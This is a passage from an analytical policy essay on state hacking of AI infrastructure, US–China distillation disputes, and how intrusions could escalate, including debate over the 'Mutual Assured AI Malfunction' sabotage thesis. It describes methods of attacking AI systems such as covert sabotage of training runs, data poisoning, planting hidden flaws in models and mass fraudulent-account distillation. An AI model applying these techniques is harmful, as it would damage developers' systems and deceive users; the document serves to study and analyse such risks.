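All three hypothetical cases assume that the victim knows what happened. Lawyers could probably classify a burnt-out data centre within days, but for a failed training run they would have to wait for engineers to rule out faulty chips and programming errors. By then, ministers might already have chosen a response.

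### Data centres as critical infrastructure

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report. The norm is voluntary and covers damage but not spying, and each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A government that lists data centres as critical warns its rivals that it would treat damage to those centres as serious.

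The UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Australia has treated data storage and processing as a critical sector since 2021. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, places data-centre and cloud providers among its sectors of high criticality. But the EU category leaves out data centres that a company runs only for itself, so a developer's own training cluster could fall outside it even though a cluster rented from a provider is covered.

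The US position is less clear. New America, a think tank, interprets NSM-22, a 2024 presidential memorandum, as designating data centres as critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists 16 critical sectors, including information technology and communications, which cover much of what data centres do, but data centres have no sector of their own. President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 in March 2025. Geyer, whose company sells protection for the kind of equipment that runs data centres, was still arguing in 2026 that they should be on the list.

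China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law protects "critical information infrastructure" in areas such as communications, energy, finance and public services. According to New America, the law also requires data centres to guard against domestic and foreign threats. Under 2021 regulations, the authorities in each sector decide which operators count as critical and notify them. There is no complete public list, so a foreign government may not know that China regards a particular computing cluster as critical.

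None of these countries has a separate category for AI training clusters.

### SolarWinds, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

The United States has had to classify three large intrusions in recent years. In the SolarWinds case, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software. Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, hacking groups that the US government attributes to China, carried out the other two.

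| | SolarWinds | Salt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it became public | December 2020 | Autumn 2024 | May 2023 |
| Access gained | Up to 18,000 customers installed the update; the hackers went further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | At least nine US telecommunications companies, including call records, some private communications and systems for court-ordered wiretaps | Networks of communications, energy, transport and water operators, in some cases for at least five years |
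| Label given by US officials | Intelligence gathering | Espionage | Pre-positioning for disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Main US response | Expulsion of ten Russian diplomats and sanctions on Russian technology firms | Sanctions on a Chinese company, a $10 million reward for information, technical advice to operators | A court-approved operation to remove malware from hundreds of routers, public warnings, technical advice to operators |

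US agencies described the SolarWinds intrusion as intelligence gathering, although Senator Dick Durbin had called it virtually a declaration of war. The agencies based the label on what the hackers had done. The hackers had ignored most of the organisations they could have entered, and had read emails and copied documents at the ones they chose. When the White House announced its response in April 2021, however, it cited what the hackers could have done. It said the access had allowed Russia's foreign intelligence service to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 systems.

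US officials also called Salt Typhoon espionage. Telecommunications is a critical sector, but phone networks also carry the calls and messages that spies want. In an August 2025 press release, CISA announced an advisory on Chinese state hackers who sought long-term access to critical infrastructure worldwide, and it described their purpose as feeding a global espionage system. American officials therefore do not treat an intrusion as preparation for attack just because it gives hackers lasting access to critical infrastructure.

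The response to Salt Typhoon also depended on trade. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a company it accused of direct involvement. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, to avoid endangering a trade truce. If the report is right, a rival could not have used the mild response to judge how seriously US security officials took the intrusion.

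In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that Volt Typhoon's choice of targets and its behaviour were not consistent with traditional espionage, and assessed with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt physical systems. Small water companies, for example, have few secrets that would justify years of effort. The hackers mostly avoided malware and used legitimate administration tools already on the network, which made them hard to notice. They collected passwords and information about industrial equipment. In one case, they had obtained details that could have let them reach water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

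This evidence is much stronger than persistent access alone, but the label is still an inference because the agencies did not report that the group had caused an outage. Infosecurity Magazine describes intelligence gathering as the main purpose of Chinese hackers' long-term access, and reports that many experts believe China is also pre-positioning.

China rejected the accusation, and in 2024 one of its cybersecurity agencies published reports claiming that the United States had invented Volt Typhoon. In April 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said that Wang Lei, a Chinese foreign ministry official, had linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The American delegation reportedly took this as a tacit admission and a warning.

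The sources also described Wang's remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous, and neither government has published a record of the meeting. The Journal's account is good evidence that American officials thought they had heard an admission, but weaker evidence that Wang intended one. If he did, he revealed little, because the United States had already exposed the campaign. A state that wants hidden access to deter a rival has to let the rival know the access exists, and it loses least by doing so after the access has been discovered.

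The reasoning that US agencies applied to Volt Typhoon would be less useful for a training cluster, because a cluster holds plenty worth stealing. A patient intruder there would look much more like Salt Typhoon.

### State hackers and AI research

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, Google's threat intelligence group reported on 8 September 2026 that state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of the year. Google's main example was UNC6508, its name for a Chinese state group that sought AI research at academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

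Google had described the same kind of campaign in June. CP24's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports that between September 2023 and November 2025 the hackers also looked for information on military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medical research. AI was one subject among several, which resembles ordinary intelligence collection. The hackers stole data for more than a year before anyone detected them. Google did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them ran a large training cluster.

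Google said in February 2026 that it had not observed advanced state-linked groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products. The later findings are consistent with this, because they concern a university's research files rather than a leading company's models.

Chinese hackers may also want to know what American officials think about AI. Proofpoint, a security firm, found a group aligned with China trying to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at US think tanks, universities and law firms from at least April 2025. Criminals steal AI data too, so a theft is not always state spying. Google saw criminals take models, prompts and source code from companies in North America and Europe and threaten to publish them unless the victims paid.

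### Distillation and the US accusations

Distillation has caused a more public dispute than any reported break-in at an AI laboratory. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

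Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and caught MiniMax before that company had released the model it was training. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence about who sent the requests is unusually specific, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the policy debate, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them.

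By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million by Zhipu (Z.ai) in 17 days of June and July. The totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover different periods. They also measure the number of requests, not how much ability each company's model gained.

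According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. As a result, Anthropic received, without breaking into any system, surveillance data from a user it believes was affiliated with the Chinese military and working credentials for a Russian government database. An official in Beijing or Moscow who learned only that an American company held this material could easily suspect espionage.

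The US government accepts some distillation. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but said large-scale covert distillation to steal US technology was unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the accusation more broadly in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic's list overlaps with theirs, but it includes Xiaomi and SenseTime and omits StepFun, as one would expect if the agencies also had evidence from other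 developers.

The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, their position was that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. The agencies therefore accused the companies of misconduct without claiming that the Chinese state had carried it out. The distinction matters because knowing about a private company's conduct does not by itself make a state legally responsible for it.

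Distillation is also a borderline case of intrusion in law. The agencies say the companies gained "unauthorized access" through proxy services and resellers, in breach of the developers' terms of use. But breaking a contract is not necessarily hacking. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information do not commit a computer crime merely by using it for an improper purpose. The claim of unauthorised access is much stronger where an operator used stolen keys or another customer's login, as Anthropic says some did.

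The NSA nevertheless treats distillation as a security matter. In its announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agency argues that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The argument concerns what China may do with the improved models, rather than damage to the developers' systems.

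The United States has so far relied on defensive advice, diplomacy and threats of economic penalties. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions on them, and Kratsios signed a White House memorandum on the problem the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Security Management reports that the administration planned to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar.

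The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes a June memorandum in which Trump ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to help protect US models from theft. The September advisory urged developers to act immediately, including by altering their models' answers to suspected distillers. A Chinese developer that trained on deliberately degraded answers might end up with a worse model, and could see this as sabotage even though the American company had changed only its own product.

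### China's answer to the accusations

In its reply of 9 September, China's commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, a spokesperson said US companies had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect the commercial interests of a few companies, and called the geographic restrictions in those companies' user agreements unfair.

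The charge of double standards has some merit. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, and CyberScoop points out that US developers face lawsuits from artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission. But training on a model whose licence allows it is different from using false identities to reach one whose owner has refused access. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), which reports the ministry's statement at length, includes no response to the claims about fake accounts and stolen credentials.

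Chinese state media also objected that the advisory offered no evidence (Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Shepard's (2026) *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* reports that the agencies did specify which American models each company had used and for what purpose. These details make the accusation more precise but do not prove it.

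China left room to calm the dispute. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss AI risks in the dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for cooperation and said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Xi was due in Washington for a summit within weeks, and both governments had reasons to keep a commercial quarrel from preventing it.

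### China as the victim

On 27 January 2025, while its app topped Apple's US download chart, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. The Chinese security firm QiAnXin reported attempts to guess users' passwords and floods of traffic meant to overwhelm the company's services. Chinese state media, citing the firm, said the password attacks came from internet addresses in the United States.

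The location of the machines does not establish who was using them. QiAnXin's researchers linked some of the traffic to HailBot and RapperBot, two networks of hijacked devices. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a man in Oregon with running RapperBot as a paid service. Someone probably did attack DeepSeek, but no public evidence shows that the US government was involved. The reported attacks made the service hard to use, but there is no sign that they reached DeepSeek's weights or training runs.

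China made a much more detailed accusation on 19 October 2025, when its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent more than two years breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates the country's standard time. Banks, power grids, telecommunications and the armed forces depend on accurate time. The ministry said the NSA began in March 2022 by stealing data from staff through a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand of mobile phone. From April 2023 it allegedly used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers and later deployed 42 specialised hacking tools.

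The ministry also accused the NSA of trying to gain access to a high-precision timing system in order to disable it later. This accusation resembles the American case against Volt Typhoon, since a time centre controls a service that many others need but seems to hold little that a spy would want. A Chinese technical agency published an analysis of the tools, but independent investigators have not confirmed who used them. The US embassy did not address the specific claims and said that China was the most active cyber threat to American networks. The claim is plausible because the United States has prepared such access before, for example in Iran, but the public evidence does not prove it.

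China has also begun to accuse individuals, as the United States has long done. In April 2025, police in Harbin offered a reward for information on three people they identified as NSA employees and accused of attacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. Like the Chinese officers indicted by the United States, these suspects are unlikely ever to appear in court. Such announcements let a government respond publicly without doing anything that would require a physical or digital reply from the other state.

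Chinese officials have warned about sabotage of AI itself. In August 2025, days after regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, the Ministry of State Security warned of data poisoning. It said harmful output from a model rises by 11.2 per cent when 0.01 per cent of the training text is false. That figure appears to come from a *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, so it may not apply to other subjects. The ministry described a general danger and did not accuse a foreign state of poisoning any particular model.

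### The lack of a confirmed case of sabotage

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging an AI training run. The closest claims are the Gladstone report's unconfirmed accounts of two attacks on US data centres, and neither describes a model being corrupted during training. The DeepSeek attacks interrupted a service, while Google and Anthropic reported campaigns that copied information or a model's answers.

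The best-documented sabotage of AI training was by an intern at ByteDance. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed him two months earlier for maliciously interfering with a research team's training work. It rejected reports that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Investigators who find tampering in a training job therefore have a confirmed precedent for sabotage by an employee, but not by a foreign state.

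The lack of a confirmed case of state sabotage is only weak evidence that no state has tried it. Well-hidden sabotage could pass for an ordinary malfunction, and a company that discovered it might keep quiet. Governments may also know of classified cases. The public record shows how officials have reacted to spying, distillation and suspected pre-positioning, but it contains no example of a government responding when it believes a rival has sabotaged one of its models.

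## How an intrusion could lead to escalation

No government is publicly known to have used force over an intrusion into AI infrastructure, so any account of how one might do so is partly guesswork. A government could strike to prevent sabotage it fears, or to stop a rival it believes is close to a decisive lead in AI. It could retaliate against the wrong state, or treat spying as an attack. Relations could also worsen slowly, as each discovered intrusion makes both states more secretive and more willing to intrude.

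Each of these paths requires several things to go wrong in turn. If a path has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, all five will happen about 3 per cent of the time. But a single belief can make several steps more likely. A leader who is convinced that AI will decide the balance of power will find more intrusions threatening, expect a bigger loss from sabotage and accept more risk to prevent it.

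### Striking first to prevent sabotage

Suppose a government finds a rival's hackers in a training cluster, or in a model-serving system that its armed forces use. Its analysts judge that the hackers may be preparing sabotage. Its leaders fear the sabotage will come soon and do serious damage, so they disable the hackers' servers first. The rival, which may only have been spying, regards this as an unprovoked attack and retaliates.

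A simple rule shows when striking first looks worthwhile. Let p be the probability of sabotage, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of acting. If acting would certainly prevent the loss, it pays when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

Suppose a government would lose 2 units, on an arbitrary scale, by acting and 10 from sabotage. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent. A government that expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else might put the loss from sabotage at 50, which would lower its threshold to 4 per cent.

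In the earlier worked example, the analysts estimated the chance of sabotage after investigators found persistent access at 9.5 per cent in a calm year and 46 per cent in a crisis. With a loss of 10, the government would strike only in the crisis, but with a loss of 50 it would strike in both cases. At the higher loss, it would strike in the calm year even before investigators found anything, because the analysts' starting estimate of 5 per cent would already be high enough.

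The rule leaves out several factors, most of which are reasons for restraint. The most important is the rival's response. If there is a one-in-four chance that the rival retaliates and causes a loss of 20, the expected loss from acting rises by 5, from 2 to 7.

The rule also compares striking only with doing nothing. A government can instead remove the intruders, change the passwords and restore the cluster from clean copies. Suppose this costs 0.5 and prevents four-fifths of the expected loss. A strike costs 1.5 more and can prevent at most the remaining fifth, so it is worth the extra cost only if sabotage is very likely. The table gives the thresholds for these invented numbers.

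| What the government takes into account | Threshold if sabotage would cost 10 | Threshold if sabotage would cost 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Striking or doing nothing | 20% | 4% |
| The same, with a possible reply by the rival | 70% | 14% |
| Striking or removing the intruders | 75% | 15% |
| Striking or removing the intruders, with a possible reply | Never worthwhile | 65% |

Once the government considers both the reply to a strike and the option of simply removing the intruders, even a 46 per cent chance of sabotage does not justify a strike at either level of loss. The least likely step towards escalation is therefore the decision that removing the intruders is not enough. For a training cluster, removal should usually be enough, since the company can stop the job for a week and lose only that week. The government is more likely to decide otherwise if commanders depend on a model-serving system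 during a crisis, because disconnecting it might harm them as much as sabotage would, or if the engineers doubt that they have found every way back into the network.

The probability of sabotage may depend on what each side expects of the other. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a spiral in which a state expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks the state is close to a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. The rival can reason in the same way, so a government that prepares to strike first may make an attack against itself more likely.

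### Acting against a rival close to a decisive lead

A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent, while preventive action aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong, whether or not it is planning an attack. Here the state that escalates is the one already spying inside its rival's network.

The spies report that a rival's model is improving much faster than expected. Analysts conclude the finished model will give the rival a decisive lead, and leaders assume the rival will use it against them. The leaders see no way to catch up in time by research, theft or negotiation, so they order the spies to wreck the training job. The rival works out who did it and retaliates.

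Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the incentive is strongest when the leading state cannot make a believable promise not to dominate the others. Such a promise is hard to make because a state that had achieved dominance could break it without fear of punishment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a gap in AI capability could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure, and that AI could help turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

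The weakest step is inferring from what spies can see that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead. An intruder can follow the progress of a training job without learning what the finished model will do for the rival's armed forces. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than using spies to follow its development. He also thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every strategically important field. If he is right, China might fail to react to a real breakthrough.

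In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds no sign that either the American or the Chinese government is considering a preventive attack. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest, in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr acknowledges that a single dramatic breakthrough could change this.

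A country with little hope of catching up might be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' AI projects nor steal their best models. If so, better security at AI companies could raise the risk of war, because it would close off these quieter options and leave such a country to choose between force and falling behind.

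### Retaliating against the wrong state or for the wrong act

This chain begins after actual or apparent harm. A training job fails, and investigators find foreign hackers in the network. The investigators may blame the wrong state, or they may identify the intruder correctly but blame it for damage that faulty chips caused. Leaders under pressure retaliate before the investigation is complete. The accused government knows it did no damage, cannot tell whether the accusation is a mistake or a pretext, and responds to the retaliation as it would to any unprovoked attack.

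Advanced AI may make such mistakes more likely. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect it to imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication. They also ask whom a victim should punish after an attack by a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator. The Hugging Face breach has since shown that this question is practical, although in that case the operator came forward.

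Retaliation cannot restore a ruined model, so the decision rule for a first strike does not apply to it. Retaliation is mainly meant to deter the next attack, and it can do that only if it hits the state responsible. Punishing an innocent state gives the guilty one a reason to attack again and may start a second dispute.

The victim therefore usually gains from waiting, and a hasty response is the easiest step towards escalation to prevent. The United States took about four months to announce its main response to the SolarWinds intrusion, and nothing suggests that the delay made the response less effective. Leaders may find it harder to wait if a company has already publicly named a culprit, or if they fear that the damage is the first of several attacks. In the second case they are considering pre-emption, and they should ask whether they could protect the remaining systems instead.

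Even if the victim correctly identifies the state responsible, it can misjudge what the intruders did. Suppose it mistakes espionage for sabotage and disables one of the other state's data centres in return. The other government knows that its hackers only copied files. It therefore has good reason to see the response as grossly excessive, and each government now believes that the other attacked first.

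### Slow deterioration

Relations can also get worse without either state making a dramatic decision. A government discovers spies in one of its companies' clusters and tells the company to publish less and let fewer foreigners in. The rival sees less of what the company is doing, assumes it has something to hide, and sends more spies. Both governments urge their companies to work faster, and each breaks into the other's networks to learn whether the other's companies are speeding up too.

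A state that fears sabotage may go beyond secrecy. Arnold argues that it has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced than it is. If a rival discovers the deception, it will have trouble believing the state's later reassurances, even honest ones.

Those who favour racing often see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

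They reject this view because they think its supporters underestimate the risks of racing and overestimate what the winner would gain. They also argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races. An intrusion matters here because a government that finds a rival's hackers copying model weights has new evidence that the rival is racing and that restraint would be foolish.

The link from spying to racing is nonetheless weak, since AI companies already race for commercial reasons and would keep racing without foreign spying. Hostile states can also tolerate mutual espionage for decades. But years of worsening relations could make the other three paths more likely. A government that once assumed a 5 per cent chance that an intrusion was preparation for sabotage may come to assume 30 per cent, without any single event to explain the change.

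### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

According to the MAIM thesis, the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that any state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence will face sabotage by its rivals. The sabotage might begin with covert interference in training and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have much less reason to seek sole control.

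The thesis is both a prediction of how states will behave and a proposal for making that behaviour safer. Delaney reduces the prediction to three premises, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that feels threatened. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives the prediction about a 25 per cent chance of being right. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can think each premise more likely than not and still expect the prediction to fail.

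#### Would superintelligence bring domination?

Hendrycks and Khoja base their fear of domination largely on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that no rival could close. The leader could use its superhuman AI researchers to develop new weapons, perhaps including some that could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

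Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get so far ahead. They put China only about six months behind the United States as of 2025 and think it could probably steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Nuclear forces might also survive an attack by a more advanced state. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant discovery would take time to test and turn into equipment an army could use.

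Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies will fail to automate research. This advice is prudent, but a leader who follows it has to give weight to an enormous loss whose probability nobody can estimate well. Under the decision rule, a loss that large can justify force on very little evidence.

#### Could rivals see it coming?

MAIM requires each state to know when a rival is getting dangerously close. Its proponents expect intelligence services to follow the rival's chips, data centres and scientists. Arnold calls these unreliable measures of progress, because a better algorithm may matter more than another data centre. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

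Arnold worries that the United States could misjudge China's progress in either direction. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and launch needless sabotage. Or it might miss a new model design and react too late. He adds that AI work is spread across many laboratories and sites, with at least a dozen American companies developing leading models, and that a breakthrough might come faster than any intelligence service could confirm it.

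Analysts disagree about how fast AI would advance. Arnold considers a scenario in which an AI system becomes superintelligent within days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections for an intelligence recursion run from months to years, which would leave time to respond. Delaney notes that MAIM depends on a moderate speed. If progress is too fast, rivals will not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage and nobody will need to sabotage its work.

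Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a limited defence. If states threaten sabotage anyway, as the thesis predicts, poor visibility means they will sometimes sabotage the wrong project.

#### Would rivals carry out the sabotage?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development highly vulnerable because data centres are large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. They add that military hackers' job is to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, even in peacetime.

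Preparing an attack is much easier to justify than ordering one. Delaney lists the options in order of severity, from cyberattacks on training jobs and hiring criminals to cut cables, through killing researchers and firing conventional missiles at data centres, to using nuclear weapons, and thinks each is less likely than the one before. Cyberattacks between states are already common, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be a radical departure from current practice.

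The milder options may not be enough. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company can move its training elsewhere and rebuild a damaged site. They also cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state that took this seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr argues that neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

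Delaney mentions that China could take the easier step of planting a hidden flaw in an American model, or claiming to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work. A false claim would require no access, and it could be believable if Chinese hackers had recently been found in the network, because investigators would struggle to prove that the hackers had changed nothing.

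It is also unclear what would trigger the sabotage. In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is an unmistakable trigger, but a country can approach superintelligence through small increases in computing power and automation, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full automation of AI research as a red line, but argue that deterrence does not need a precise one. They note that no rival has taken down the US power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly how it would respond. The comparison is imperfect because everyone notices when a grid fails, whereas only people inside a laboratory may know when its AI systems take over all of its research.

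#### Would the leader back down?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed before the attack comes.

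Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful because it would steer a rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival protected its projects heavily and refused to negotiate, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider stronger action.

Companies need better security to keep out thieves, but under MAIM a rival could treat the same measures as a sign of aggression. Delaney therefore lists avoiding level 5 security, the highest on RAND's scale, among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour. This is a new form of the security dilemma, in which a government becomes suspicious because another has protected itself against intrusion.

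The two camps also disagree about who would be the aggressor. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that it could count as an act of war. Their argument has little support in existing law, because training a model is not an armed attack. Even so, if one government thought it was defending itself against domination and the other thought it was defending a lawful industry, both would feel justified in escalating.

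#### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney say nuclear deterrence worked because an attack would be visible, its source would be clear and retaliation would almost certainly succeed. They think AI sabotage does not reliably meet any of these conditions.

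Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test because MAIM relies on disrupting a project in advance, not on retaliation, so sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This is a good answer as far as the saboteur's aims go. But the victim will still want to know who did it, and anonymous sabotage of an important project could lead to retaliation against the wrong state.

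Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He argues that peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal response to a threat. In their critique, he and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's progress so anxiously that misperception would become very likely.

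### When the threat of sabotage might be stable

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a scenario much like the one MAIM describes, which they call Threat of Sabotage. AI progress slows because countries sabotage each other's projects or hold back for fear of being sabotaged. Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. They say this scenario would slow AI development and need little cooperation between governments. They regard it as a possible step towards a halt, but rate its risk of war as high.

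Its stability would depend partly on timing. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to advance secretly beyond the level of AI that its rivals tolerate. The rivals have to discover the attempt, agree on a response and carry out the sabotage within that time. Suppose they need four months to discover it and two more to act. With a breakout time of nine months, they have three months to spare, which they can use to check their evidence. If better algorithms cut the breakout time to five months, they are a month short, and would have to act on suspicion or accept that they may be too late.

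Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling some of their data centres, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be enough if AI systems could already automate research, because a country might then advance quickly even with limited computing power. Countries might also have to delete their most capable models, which would be hard for others to confirm.

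Sabotage may be hard to repeat, because defenders learn from each attack and close the gap it exposed. A state that relies on sabotage may therefore gradually run out of methods. If the state expects to lose its access, it has a reason to use that access early.

Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough to let rival states see each other's progress and interfere with it. The leading American companies may already be close to this balance, if the reports placing OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3 are correct. The balance would be difficult to keep, because a weakness that lets in one country's spies may also let in another's, and criminals with better AI tools may soon be able to do what only states can do today.

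### Does spying reassure or alarm?

The most important disagreement for AI infrastructure is over whether spying itself makes escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain "visible and vulnerable" to each other. A government that can see into a rival's laboratory does not have to assume the worst, and if it also knows that it could stop a dangerous project later, it can wait. On this view, access to a rival's training cluster makes an early attack less likely, partly because the government is reassured by its ability to do damage.

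Arnold thinks the same spying could cause escalation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some freedom to spy, but he notes that botched missions still led to dangerous moments. He doubts that either the United States or China would accept intrusions into its AI laboratories for the sake of stability. An intruder who can measure progress can often steal the methods behind it, so the victim may think the spying is meant to help the other side win.

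Both arguments can be right because they concern different governments. The state that is spying may be reassured by what it finds, while the victim is alarmed only if it detects the intrusion. Suppose Chinese spies establish that an American training run is nowhere near superintelligence. The Chinese government is reassured, but the Americans who discover the intrusion don't know what the spies concluded. They know only that foreign hackers have the permissions needed to wreck the run.

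Spies may also find that the rival is further ahead than anyone thought, which would make preventive action more attractive. Better information reduces the risk of attacking a harmless project by mistake, but it cannot remove a conflict of interest over a project that really is threatening.

A public doctrine of sabotage could make innocent spying harder to recognise. If the rival had announced that it was prepared to sabotage threatening AI projects, the analysts in the worked example might reasonably begin a calm year with an estimate of 20 per cent rather than 5. Finding persistent access would then raise their estimate to 33 per cent instead of 9.5. The higher figure would exceed the simple 20 per cent threshold for striking first, even though the intruder had behaved the same way.

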